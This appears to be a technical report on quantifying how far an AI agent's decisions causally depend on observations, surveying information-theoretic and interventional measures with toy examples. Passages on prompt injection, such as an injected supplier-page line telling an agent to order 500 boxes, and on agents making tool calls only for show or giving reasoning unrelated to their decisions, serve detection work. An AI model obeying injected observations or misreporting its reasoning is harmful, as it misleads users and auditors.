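# Measuring how much of an agent's decisions causally depend on external observations

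## Observations, internal state and what causal dependence means

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and taking in the result. Its choices are shaped partly by observations, which arrive from outside while it works, such as a database query result, a web page or a temperature reading. They are also shaped by its internal state, which consists of its trained weights, its stored memory and the text it has produced so far. A decision causally depends on an observation to the extent that a different observation, with everything else unchanged, would have led to a different decision. An agent's visible behaviour seldom shows whether a decision depended on an observation, because the agent can query a database and then do what it would have done anyway.

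### The agent loop

The basic model of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and reward. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes this model with four variables that change at each time step t: the world state w, the observation o, the agent's memory state m and the action a.

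wₜ ~ P(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
oₜ ~ P(oₜ | wₜ)
mₜ ~ P(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, oₜ)
aₜ ~ P(aₜ | mₜ)

The world's new state depends on its previous state and the agent's last action, and it produces an observation. The agent updates its memory with that observation and then chooses an action from memory alone, so the observation can affect the action only through the memory state.

An agent built on a language model runs the same loop in text. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) presents it as a short program. The program appends the user's instruction to a list of messages. On every turn, it assembles a context (everything the model will read), passes this to the model and appends the response. If the response requests a tool, such as a search engine or an ordering system, the program runs the tool, appends the result and repeats the loop. If the response doesn't request a tool, the task ends and the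 program consolidates the record into durable memory.

Engineers call this surrounding program the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) points out that the model retains nothing from one step to the next except what the harness puts back into its context. The model's weights stay fixed during the run, so for these agents m in the equations is the context plus any memory the harness keeps outside it. The harness can also shorten what goes into the context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes harnesses that compress long tool outputs, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) notes that ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long. A value that a tool returned may therefore never have reached the model, and anyone measuring dependence has to start from the context the harness sent.

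Suppose a user tells an agent to reorder paper if stock is below 20. The agent calls a stock tool, which returns 12, and places an order. When it decides to order, its context contains the user's instruction and the tool result, perhaps a memory record about the usual supplier, and perhaps its own reasoning that 12 is below 20. The question is how much of the decision to order was due to the tool result.

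The 12 that the tool returned seems to have triggered the order, but the decision didn't depend on that number alone. Without the instruction, a 12 would have triggered nothing, and a badly built agent might have placed the order no matter what the tool returned.

### Dependence as the result of an intervention

The standard way to make the question exact is a structural causal model. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, describes it as a set of equations in which each one represents the process that gives a variable its value. For the paper order three will do:

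S = f(U₁)
R = g(S, U₂)
D = h(I, R, M, U₃)

S is the amount of paper on the shelf, R is the reading, I is the instruction, M is the agent's internal state and D is the decision whether to order. The U terms stand for everything the model leaves unexplained, including how much the office printed, faults in the stock tool and the random sampling a language model uses to pick its words. The equations run in one direction only, so changing R may change D, but changing D doesn't change the earlier R.

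An intervention, written do(R = 80), deletes the second equation and puts R = 80 in its place. The other equations stay as they were. The shelf still holds 12 reams, but the agent reads 80. The effect of the reading is then a contrast between two such settings:

P(order | do(R = 12)) − P(order | do(R = 80))

This is close to 1 for an agent that follows the instruction and 0 for one that ignores the tool. The result depends on both values, not just the 12. If the comparison were 12 against 15, the first agent would also score 0, because both readings require an order. The probabilities matter too, because a model that samples its words may make a different decision on a re-run even if nothing has changed.

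This kind of experiment is unusually easy to run on software agents. OpenAI notes that developers can send a model any sequence of user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never generated. An analyst whose harness stores its messages can change the 12 in the tool result to 80 and call the model again. If the edit comes several steps before the decision, the analyst must also specify whether the steps in between stay fixed (the direct effect) or can change (the total effect).

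### Why matching readings and orders prove little

Suppose that paper deliveries come on Monday afternoons and that stock doesn't fall below 20 until the following Monday morning. One agent reads the tool result and orders paper if stock is below 20. A second agent has a stored note to order paper on Mondays, so it uses the date at the top of its context and ignores the reading. Over a year of working days, both agents order every Monday and on no other day, always after a reading below 20, so their records of readings and orders are identical.

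An analyst now sets the reading by hand, low or high, without regard to the day. The first agent orders whenever the reading is low. The second orders on one working day in five whatever the reading is, so the effect of the reading on it is zero, even though P(order | low) in its records is 1. The two quantities differ in how they weight the days:

P(order | low) = Σ P(order | day, low) · P(day | low)
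P(order | do(low)) = Σ P(order | day, low) · P(day)

In the records, low readings occur only on Mondays, so the first sum contains only Monday. The second sum gives Monday its usual weight of one fifth. Calculating it also requires knowing what the agent does with a low reading on a Tuesday. Longer records would not include such a case, so someone has to create one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the do-operator fundamentally different from conditioning for this reason, and Pearl argues more generally that associations alone cannot substantiate a causal claim.

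Déletang and colleagues produced the same failure in trained agents. Their agents walked through a T-shaped maze to collect a reward pill at one of two ends. The floor was either grass or sand. Agent A had trained only on mazes where the floor type matched the side of the pill, while agent B had trained on all four combinations. When the experimenters only watched the agents in matched mazes, both went left in 99.6% of the runs with the pill on the left. When they set the pill's position independently of the floor, B's figure stayed at 99.6% and A's fell to 53.6%, which suggested that A had been following the floor. They confirmed this by setting the floor type. A then went to the side it associated with that floor in about 99% of runs, and B did so in about half. The mazes are simple, but the experimenters knew how each agent had trained, so they could check the diagnosis, which is rarely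 possible with a commercial language model.

Richer logs do not solve this problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the instructions, tool calls and outputs, memory operations and stated reasoning that agent systems record. It separates relations that a harness can log directly, such as "this step used that output", from counterfactual dependence, which an analyst generally has to infer by replaying the run, removing something from it, or using a similar method. It treats the agent's own account as the weakest evidence, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. For example, the Monday agent could write "12 is below 20, so I will order" even though that comparison did not affect its decision.

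### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Information theory supplies three quantities that recur in attempts to put a number on dependence. Entropy measures how uncertain a decision is before anyone looks at its causes:

H(D) = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d)

Entropy is measured in bits. A decision that never varies has 0 bits, and an even choice between two options has 1 bit. Both office agents order on one working day in five, which gives 0.72 bits.

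Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once the reading is known, where H(D | R) is the average entropy of the decision that remains:

I(R; D) = H(D) − H(D | R)

In the office records, the mutual information between reading and order is 0.72 bits for both agents. This is the maximum possible, because an order followed exactly when the reading was low. The two agents score the same because mutual information measures association. If the analyst instead sets each reading to low or high at random, with equal probability, the same formula gives 0 bits for the Monday agent and 1 bit for the threshold agent.

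Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same options:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(d) log₂ (P(d) / Q(d))

The KL divergence between two action distributions is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose an agent orders in 95% of runs when the reading is 12 and in 50% when it is 80. The divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.71 bits, and that of the second from the first is 1.20 bits, so a reported figure needs its direction. It also needs a description of what was compared. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use a KL divergence to track how far an agent's context has drifted from its starting point, which measures change in the input and does not show whether any decision changed.

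### Where the agent ends

All of this presupposes a boundary between the agent and the outside, but there is no natural one. A memory record stating that stock stood at 12 on Friday is a past observation, and a file the agent opens may hold a note it wrote an hour ago. Even the weights were shaped by training data, most of which came from the world. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) proposes letting an agent read and write a memory store at every step of its reasoning, with as little overhead as reading its own context. In such an agent, consulting a record and remembering would differ mostly in implementation.

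*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency presupposes a boundary between the agent and its environment, and that several boundaries are usually defensible. For example, if a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, an analyst can count the whole network as the agent or only its last few layers, and important quantities change with the choice. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated agents, also warns that an agent's boundary cannot always be drawn in advance.

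An agent can use its own position as a memory. In another maze, Déletang and colleagues showed an agent a cue at the start of a corridor that indicated which way to turn at the end. An agent with no internal memory still turned correctly in about 98% of runs. The experimenters suspected that it kept to one wall as a reminder, so they pushed it to the opposite wall halfway along. It then turned correctly in 10.7% of runs after one cue and 0.4% after the other, while an agent with internal memory stayed at 99.6%. The view of the wall was an observation by any ordinary definition, but for the agent without internal memory, the information in it came from the agent's own earlier choice.

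A dependence score therefore needs a stated convention. From here on, this report classifies each piece of information by where its content came from, regardless of the type of message that contains it.

| What the model reads or carries | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Tool result, web page, sensor reading, date stamp | Observation |
| The request of the user or operator | Instruction |
| A document pasted below the request | Observation |
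| A memory record from an earlier session | Internal state |
| A note the agent wrote, read back through a tool | Internal state |
| The agent's own summary of a tool result | Internal state |
| Trained weights | Internal state |

The third row follows a distinction that OpenAI also draws, that quoted text inside a user's message has no authority of its own. Under the fourth row, an agent that orders today because it remembers Friday's reading of 12 scores zero on observations, even though a fact about the shelf caused the order. But if memory records counted as observations, an agent that checked nothing today would score as though it had. The Monday agent depends on the date stamp, which is an observation, but not on the stock reading, so reports should always state which observation a score concerns.

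### Who wants the number

If an agent orders paper when the tool returned 120, it may have misread the number or never used it. Someone debugging the agent needs to know which, because the two faults need different repairs. They can test this by changing the number and seeing whether the decision changes.

Others want to know whether an agent's work depends on its evidence. *CausalArmor* (2026) notes that researchers already test this for generated text by removing retrieved passages and checking whether the text changes. A correct answer does not prove that the agent relied on the right evidence. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an email agent asked to send a contract to Alice. Its context contains both a trusted directory entry and a stale address from memory. The agent may pick the right recipient and still be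 sensitive to the stale address, which it could use if the directory entry were missing.

A strong influence is a warning sign for defenders against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an observation. OpenAI trains its models to trust tool outputs least and to ignore malicious instructions in them. According to *AttriGuard* (2026), the user's instruction is normally the main cause of the next tool call, while observations supply evidence and parameters, and an attack makes the observations decisive. In the paper order, however, the reading is decisive without an attacker because the user told the agent to decide based on it. A raw influence score is therefore an unreliable alarm, so *AttriGuard* tests whether the user's task would still justify the call if observations could supply only evidence and parameters. An order based on a reading of 12 passes that test, but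 one based on a line on a supplier's web page telling the agent to order 500 boxes fails.

Auditors investigate after the fact, often with one recorded run and a disputed order. They need to establish what influenced the agent and, separately, whether that influence was permitted.

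## Choosing a quantity that expresses the dependence

Several formulas measure how much an agent's decisions depend on an observation, and they can give completely different results for the same agent. Most come from information theory and describe a set of runs, because they need probabilities that a single decision doesn't provide. In the formulas below, A is the action the agent chooses, O is the observation under study and M is the internal state. The instruction stays fixed throughout.

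### Mutual information, with and without conditioning

The simplest candidate is the mutual information between action and observation:

I(A;O) = H(A) − H(A | O)

Because this measures association, the Monday agent in the paper-order example scored 0.72 bits on a reading it ignored.

The obvious repair is to hold the agent's other inputs fixed. Conditional mutual information does this:

I(A;O | M) = H(A | M) − H(A | O, M)

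Conditional mutual information measures how much the observation helps predict the decision for someone who already knows M. If M includes everything else that influences the decision, a common cause no longer makes an unused observation look influential. But conditioning on M can also hide real influence. In the office records, the date determines whether the reading is low, so the reading adds nothing for an analyst who knows the date. Conditioning on the date therefore gives 0 bits for both the Monday agent and the threshold agent, even though the threshold agent does use the reading. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) describes the general problem that if one cause is a near-perfect copy of another, its conditional mutual information with the effect is close to zero however strongly it acts.

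Both quantities are averages over situations, so they can hide large differences between one situation and another. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measured influence in one situation at a time, though in the opposite direction, from a robot's action to an object on a table. The robot arm can move the object only when it is within reach, so its influence is zero in many situations and large in a few. Applying the same approach to observations gives I(A;O | M = m), the influence of an observation on an agent in one internal state. An auditor examining a single disputed order would usually want this value more than the average.

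### Three agents with no unique percentage

The dependence share may not be unique, even with perfect data and a fully known mechanism. Three small agents show why. In each, O and M are single bits, and O is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Suppose an agent pays an invoice exactly when the invoice has arrived (O = 1) and a stored policy permits payment (M = 1), so its action is A = O AND M. The two bits are independent, and each is 1 half the time. The agent pays in a quarter of runs, so its action has 0.811 bits of entropy. If an analyst learns O first, the remaining entropy is 0 bits when O = 0 and 1 bit when O = 1, or 0.5 bits on average. Learning O therefore removes 0.311 bits, which is 38% of the total. If the analyst learns M first, 0.5 bits remain on average, and learning O removes all of them, which makes O's share 62%. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in whether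 O is counted first or last.

A second agent toggles a switch when a sensor reading differs from its remembered setting, so A = O XOR M, again with independent bits. Neither bit alone gives any information about the action, but together they determine it. O therefore gets 0% if counted first and 100% if counted last. The previous section's simple contrast between two observations is also zero when averaged over M, even though changing O changes the action for any fixed M.

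The third agent raises an alarm if either a live alert (O) or a stored copy of it (M) is present, so M = O and A = O OR M. Deleting only the live alert (setting O to 0) changes nothing because the copy is still there, and deleting only the copy changes nothing because the live alert is still there. An analyst who removes one source at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, but removing both silences the alarm. The result also depends on the kind of edit. Inserting a false alert when there was none raises the alarm, so an observation can be unnecessary for a decision and still be able to change it.

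| Agent | Entropy of the action | Credit to O if counted first | Credit to O if counted last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = O AND M | 0.811 bits | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits |
| A = O XOR M | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A = O OR M, with M a copy of O | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

XOR is the standard example of synergy, where two sources determine the action only together. The alarm is an example of redundancy, where either source alone would have been enough.

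### The chain rule and two measures of autonomy

The ambiguity comes from the chain rule for mutual information, which splits the same total in two ways:

I(A; O, M) = I(A;O) + I(A;M | O)
I(A; O, M) = I(A;M) + I(A;O | M)

The top line attributes everything the observation can predict to the observation and the remainder to the internal state. The bottom line does the reverse. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) set out both splits for biological systems and interpreted them as attributing the same regularities either to the organism or to its environment.

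Bertschinger and colleagues had already built a measure of autonomy on each split in *Autonomy* (2008). They wanted to know how far a system's next state, Sₙ₊₁, comes from its own current state, Sₙ, when the environment is in state Eₙ. In their simplest form, the two measures are:

A₀ = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)
A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

The autonomy measure A₀ attributes effects to the environment first, and Bertschinger and colleagues recommend it for systems that can't influence their environment. A* attributes effects to the system first and suits systems with full control of their environment. A tool-using agent fits neither description, because it writes its own search queries and edits files that it later reads, but doesn't control what the web contains. For mixed cases like this, *Autonomy* proposes a "causal" version of the measure for systems whose interaction structure is known. This version removes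 the doubt about which influenced the other, but synergy remains a problem because neither the system nor the environment produces the effect alone.

Applying these measures to a language-model agent also requires changing what they predict from the system's next state to the agent's action, which is a safer target. If an analyst treats the agent's context as its state, the next state contains the latest tool result word for word, so the observation would score highly even if the agent never acted on it.

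A percentage also needs a denominator, which can be the full entropy of the action, including the random sampling of words, or only the part that O and M explain together. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) divided A₀ by the total information that agent and environment jointly supplied. In one of its tasks, A₀ fell when measured in bits, but its share of the total rose because the total fell faster. Reports should therefore give the bits as well as the percentage. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) reviewed a wider range of autonomy measures and found no consensus on a rigorous, quantifiable definition.

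### What Shapley averaging and information decomposition settle

Shapley averaging, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, offers a compromise between the two orders. The analyst lists every order in which the sources could be counted, calculates each source's credit in each order, and takes the average. With two sources, the credit to the observation is:

φ(O) = ½ I(A;O) + ½ I(A;O | M)

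The credits always add up to the total, which makes the rule convenient for reports. In the invoice example, O gets 0.406 of the 0.811 bits. In the switch and alarm examples, it gets 0.5 of 1 bit. O's share is exactly 50% in all three cases, although the agents respond very differently when someone deletes the observation.

Shapley averaging gives every order of counting equal weight, which is a reasonable convention but not a fact about the agent. It also requires the analyst to decide what counts as one source. If the alarm agent stores its copy of the alert in two memory records and the analyst counts them separately, the live alert's share falls from a half to a third, even though the agent behaves exactly as before. An operator could therefore lower an agent's reported dependence on observations by splitting its memory into more files.

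Partial information decomposition (PID) avoids merging these cases. It divides the total information into four parts:

I(A; O, M) = redundant + unique to O + unique to M + synergistic
I(A;O) = redundant + unique to O
I(A;M) = redundant + unique to M

The redundant part is available from either source alone, while the synergistic part is available only from both together. The two orders give different results because O receives its unique part and the redundant part when counted first, but its unique part and the synergistic part when counted last. Splitting the redundant and synergistic parts equally between the sources gives the Shapley result.

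PID has four unknowns but only three equations, so it needs one more definition. If no part can be negative, the equations are enough to show that the switch is entirely synergistic and the alarm entirely redundant. For the invoice agent, they show only that the redundant part and the part unique to O add up to 0.311 bits, so the redundant part could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits.

There are arguments for both ends of that range. O and M are independent, which suggests zero redundancy. But when both are 0, either one alone is enough to show that the agent won't pay, which suggests that they overlap. Ingel and colleagues mainly used a definition based only on how each source separately relates to the outcome. O and M relate to the payment in the same way, so under that definition neither has any unique information, and there are 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Ingel and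 colleagues note that there is still no unifying PID measure. They tentatively prefer unique information as a measure of autonomy, reasoning that autonomy is about what only the agent's own state provides.

Partial information decomposition (PID) is better for understanding an agent because it shows whether two sources duplicate or complement each other. If a report must give one percentage per source, Shapley averaging is better, provided the report also lists the sources.

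### Observations that arrive over time

An agent acts repeatedly, so it is tempting to treat its log as two time series, one of observations and one of actions. Transfer entropy measures how much past observations help predict the next action once the analyst knows the agent's past actions:

T(O→A) = I(Aₜ; Oₚₐₛₜ | Aₚₐₛₜ)

Transfer entropy can badly misstate causal influence when an agent's actions feed back into its observations. Suppose a status page reports an agent's last lamp setting, and the agent sets the lamp to whatever the page reports. The agent's past settings predict the next one perfectly, so the page adds no information and the transfer entropy is zero. Yet anyone who edits the page can switch the lamp. Janzing and colleagues analyse an equivalent pair of processes that copy each other. They concede that perfect copying is a slightly unfair test, because the records would look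 the same if the two processes never interacted. But the problem persists when copying is imperfect. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, their formulas give a transfer entropy of 0.06 bits and a causal influence of 0.92 bits.

Seth's G-autonomy, from *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), approaches the question from the agent's side. It measures how much a variable's own past improves predictions of its future, compared with predictions from the past of external variables. In the usual form of Granger measures, this is a logarithm of two prediction errors:

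G-autonomy = ln [ Var(error using Oₚₐₛₜ) / Var(error using Oₚₐₛₜ and Aₚₐₛₜ) ]

A G-autonomy of zero means that the agent's own past adds nothing to the prediction of its behaviour, and a high value means that it adds a lot. The method fits linear regressions to numerical series, which suits a motor speed better than a choice between tools. A linear model would also completely miss the dependence in the XOR agent. Because G-autonomy measures prediction, an agent can seem autonomous when its past actions only reflect an observation that nobody logged.

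### Cutting the link from observation to action

Janzing and colleagues instead define dependence by what would happen if someone cut the link between cause and effect. They picture each arrow in a causal graph as a wire. The analyst cuts the wire from O to A and feeds the open end with random observations, drawn at their usual frequencies but without regard to anything else in the run. The strength of the arrow is the KL divergence between the original behaviour and the behaviour after the cut:

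C(O→A) = Σ P(a, o, m) log₂ [ P(a | o, m) / Σₒ′ P(a | o′, m) P(o′) ]

This distinguishes the two office agents. After the cut, the threshold agent gets a low reading on one day in five regardless of the date, so it misses most Mondays and orders on some other days. The strength of the arrow from reading to order is 0.72 bits for this agent and 0 for the Monday agent, because the cut doesn't change when the Monday agent orders.

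The records contain no low reading on a Tuesday, so an analyst has to simulate the cut. Janzing and colleagues suggest shuffling the recorded values of the cause. For a software agent, this means swapping tool results between runs and calling the model again. Some swaps will produce odd contexts, such as a stock report for the wrong office, and the agent may then react to the oddity.

Arrow strength satisfies several conditions that Janzing and colleagues consider natural. It equals the mutual information between O and A when O is the only cause of A. It is never smaller than I(A;O | M), and the two are equal when O and M are independent. The invoice agent therefore scores 0.5 bits and the switch agent 1 bit. The alarm agent, for which I(A;O | M) is 0, scores 0.5 bits because a random alert sometimes raises a false alarm.

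Arrow strengths don't add up to a total, so they can't be read as percentages. In the switch example, each arrow has a strength of 1 bit, and together they also have a strength of 1 bit. In the alarm example, each arrow has a strength of 0.5 bits, but cutting both gives 1.21 bits, which is more than the entropy of the action. Redundancy can also hide an influence completely. Janzing and colleagues describe a decoder that takes a majority vote over several copies of one bit. Similarly, if an agent reads three identical web pages and follows the majority, each page scores zero, but the three together score 1 bit. Analysts who suspect duplicated evidence need to cut groups of observations as well as single ones.

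A strong arrow also doesn't show where the information originated. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) argues that arrow strength is therefore not a contribution analysis. Such measures don't distinguish between what a variable inherited from its causes and what it generated itself. The lamp agent depends strongly on its status page, but the page only returns the agent's earlier choice.

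Finally, the score depends on how often each observation occurs. Suppose a stop signal appears in one run in 1,000, and the agent stops if and only if it appears. The mutual information is only 0.011 bits, because the signal is almost always absent. The channel capacity, which is the highest mutual information any mix of signals could produce, is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues prefer to use actual frequencies, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. Capacity is more relevant for a safety test, where the analyst can insert as many stop signals as needed.

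### Informative messages that nobody used

The causal influence of communication (CIC) comes from research on agents that learn to talk to each other. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster et al., 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages carry information about what it has seen or will do, from positive listening, in which the messages affect the receiver. Most measures in use at the time detected only signalling.

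CIC measures listening. The analyst fixes a situation s, replaces the incoming message with each possible alternative o in turn, and records the receiver's action probabilities. CIC is the mutual information between message and action within that situation, averaged over many situations:

CIC = averageₛ Σₒ P(o | s) Σₐ P(a | s, do(o)) log [ P(a | s, do(o)) / P(a | s) ]

P(a | s) is the average of the action probabilities over the messages. It is important to calculate the information separately in each situation. An older measure pooled messages and actions across all games, so it could miss a receiver that used the same message differently in different games. The XOR agent similarly shows zero dependence on average but complete dependence in each situation.

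Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on games in which each agent's reward depended on both agents' actions. The rewards changed every round, and the agents could exchange messages before acting. The messages appeared meaningful because the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.20 in games with two actions per player and 0.54 in games with eight, compared with 0.001 and 0.016 for random messages.

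The receivers almost never used the messages. CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of cases in the two-action games and 99.9% in the eight-action games. The formula implies a minimum of zero, but the published CIC values start at the logarithm of the number of possible messages, so only the excess above that is informative. The excess averaged 0.022 in the smallest games and 0.000 in the largest. In a further test, the experimenters made communication impossible throughout training by replacing every message with a random one before it arrived. The agents' messages still predicted their own actions about as well as before.

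The correlation arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so information about the action leaked into the message. When the experimenters gave messages a separate network, most of the correlation disappeared, although 0.12 remained in the four-action games. The receivers had little reason to use the messages, which added almost nothing to what the reward table already revealed about the other player's move. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes another obstacle. While a sender's messages are still close to random, the receiver's best policy can be to ignore them, and the sender then gets no reward for improving them.

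These were tiny agents that learned their signals from nothing, so the result doesn't predict how often a modern language model ignores its tools. The measure itself can be applied to tool results and web pages, but not with the original weights. Lowe and colleagues weight each message by how likely the sender was to send it in that situation. A database usually returns one answer in a given situation, so that answer would get all the weight, and CIC would be zero even for an agent that follows the database exactly. The analyst therefore has to choose plausible alternatives and how to weight them, and the score depends on that choice. For example, the threshold agent's earlier score of 1 bit came from making low and high readings equally likely, and it would fall to 0.72 bits if only one reading in five were low. Seitzer and colleagues proved that, for their own version of the measure, the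 weights affect the size of a non-zero score but not whether the score is zero, provided every alternative has some weight.

The original CIC covers one message and the next action. Eccles and colleagues extended it to all earlier messages by comparing the agent's action probabilities with those of a second model trained to predict them without the messages:

CIC(x) ≈ KL( P(a | x) ‖ P(a | x without messages) )

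The second model is included because blanking the messages can give misleading results. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail on an unfamiliar blank input even if the message contained nothing useful. The same concern applies to the leave-one-out score, which removes one piece of the input and rescores the action.

### Whether an agent has reason to respond

Response incentives describe what an ideal agent would do, whereas the measures above describe what an agent does or how well its behaviour can be predicted. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, derive response incentives from a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with added nodes for the agent's decision and its utility (what it is trying to achieve). A response incentive exists for a variable if the decision of an optimal policy would change when that variable changes. The policy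 is fixed before the change, so the agent can't adapt its strategy to the experiment.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. He has an incentive to respond to the forecast because it is connected to the weather, which affects the grass he cares about. He also has an incentive to respond to the weather itself, insofar as the forecast reports it. The newspaper has no such connection to the grass, so an optimal policy ignores it. They also describe the value of information, which is how much better Mr Jones can expect to do with the forecast than without it.

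The diagram does not show what the real Mr Jones does, since it would be the same if he watered the lawn whenever the newspaper arrived and never looked at the forecast. The graphical test also gives only a yes or no, not a degree of response, and a yes means only that the structure allows an incentive to respond. In the office, stock affects whether the company runs out of paper, so the graph allows an incentive to respond to the reading. But if low stock occurs on Mondays and only on Mondays, an agent loses nothing by using the date instead.

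The diagram is most useful as a standard for judging a measured score. If an agent responds to an observation that an optimal agent would ignore, the analyst should check for a spurious habit or a prompt injection. If it ignores an observation that it has good reason to use, it may have made the tool call only for show. The analyst needs both the diagram and an intervention on the actual agent to make either judgement.

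| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the observation predict the action? | Mutual information | Counts a common cause as dependence |
| Does it add anything for someone who knows the agent's other inputs? | Conditional mutual information | Falls to zero if those inputs duplicate it |
| Do past observations improve on past actions as predictors? | Transfer entropy | Fails when actions feed back into observations |
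| Does the agent's own past improve on past observations? | G-autonomy | Assumes linear, numerical series |
| How much of the agent's next state comes from its current one? | A₀ or A* | The choice between them fixes the order of credit |
| How much would behaviour change if the observation were random? | Arrow strength | Strengths don't add up to a total |
| Does changing the observation change the action in a given situation? | CIC | Depends on the alternatives tried |
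| What percentage should a report give each source? | Shapley averaging | Hides synergy and redundancy; depends on how sources are grouped |
| Do the sources duplicate or complete each other? | PID | No agreed definition of redundancy |
| Would an optimal agent respond to the observation? | Response incentive | Yes or no only, and silent about the actual agent |

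## Testing the measures on small agents that can be computed exactly

The measures in the previous section give different answers even for agents with two input bits and one output. To see how such measures behave on agents that have learned a task, researchers have applied them to agents small enough for a computer to list every state. A network of eight on/off units, for example, has 256 states, and a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other fully describes its behavior. Researchers can use this table to check whether a measure has attributed an action to a sensor reading that could not have changed that action.

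Even with an exact table, definitions of cause can disagree. In *What Caused What?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2019) discuss an election with three candidates and seven voters. Five people vote for the winner and two for the runner-up, and four votes are always enough to win. Their method identifies four of the winner's five voters as the cause and leaves open which four. An older definition counts a vote as a cause if it would matter under some other arrangement of the votes, which makes all seven voters causes, including the two who voted for the runner-up. The rules of the election are fully known, so the disagreement is only about what "cause" means. Tests on small agents can show what a measure responds to and how large its estimation error is, but they can't settle which definition to use.

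### Tracing an action back to its sources

In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel and colleagues evolved simulated agents that catch or avoid falling blocks. Each agent is three squares wide and moves left or right along the bottom of a grid, while a block drifts down diagonally. Its brain has up to eight on/off units: two sensors, two motors and four internal units. A sensor switches on when a block is directly above it at any height. The agent can't tell from a single reading which way the block is moving, so it needs some memory in every version of the task.

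The experimenters varied the number of sensors and the difficulty of the task. For each condition, they ran 50 separate evolutions of 30,000 generations, with 100 agents per generation, and favoured agents that handled more blocks correctly.

| Condition | Sensors | Blocks to catch | Blocks to avoid | Evolutions reaching 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 49 of 50 |
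| One sensor | 1 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 11 of 50 |
| Hard task | 2 | Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |

To find the direct causes of an action, they used the method from *What Caused What?*. For each motor, it searches all combinations of sensors and internal units one step earlier and picks the one with the greatest causal strength, α. In simplified form, this is:

α = log₂ [ p(earlier state | motor state) / p(earlier state | motor state, link cut) ]

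The calculation gives every possible earlier state equal weight. Janzing and colleagues, whose measure of arrow strength also relies on cutting links, weight states by how often they occur. Albantakis and colleagues accept this weighting for measuring average influence, but argue that the cause of one particular event shouldn't depend on how common the event is.

At step 15 of one trial, for example, an agent moved right, with motor M1 off and motor M2 on. M1 was off because sensor S2 and internal unit D were both on, with a strength of 1.415 bits (a probability ratio of about 2.7). M2 was on because S2 was on and internal units B and C were off, with a strength of 0.415 bits. The joint state of the two motors had the same cause as M2 and added another 0.415 bits. The experimenters split each strength equally among the units in the cause, so S2 gets half of the first and a third of each of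 the others. Internal units therefore account for 1.26 of the 2.245 bits, or 56%.

The other sensor, S1, is connected to both motors but did not help cause this move. It did help cause the move when the agent went right again at step 32. The same action can therefore have different causes at different times, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show which connections mattered.

Looking only at direct causes can also be misleading. If a sensor reading passes through one internal unit on its way to the motors, a one-step analysis attributes the action entirely to that unit, even though the reading determined the action. In the basic agent model at the start of this report, the agent chooses its action from memory alone, so this analysis would always attribute the action entirely to internal state.

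Juel and colleagues therefore traced the causes backwards. They took all the units that had contributed to the action (S2, B, C and D in the example), looked for the causes of their joint state one step earlier, and repeated this. They stopped after 15 steps, or earlier if only sensors remained, which meant that the action came entirely from outside.

Among direct causes, internal units had a larger share in the one-sensor condition than in the baseline. In the hard task their share was similar to the baseline's, but the causes involved more units. When the experimenters traced the causes further back, both difficult conditions had longer and more varied causal chains than the baseline, with greater total strength from both sensors and internal units. Only the one-sensor agents had a larger internal share. Juel and colleagues suggest that these agents used memory to compensate for the missing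 sensor, while the hard-task agents had to take more context into account. The density of connections to the motors hardly differed between conditions, so these differences could not have been found from the wiring.

Some of the difference in internal share between one-sensor and two-sensor brains could come from the counting rule itself. If a cause included every available input, sensors would get two sixths of the credit in a two-sensor brain and one fifth in a one-sensor brain. The one-sensor results also rely mainly on the 11 successful evolutions, which may not be typical of agents with one sensor.

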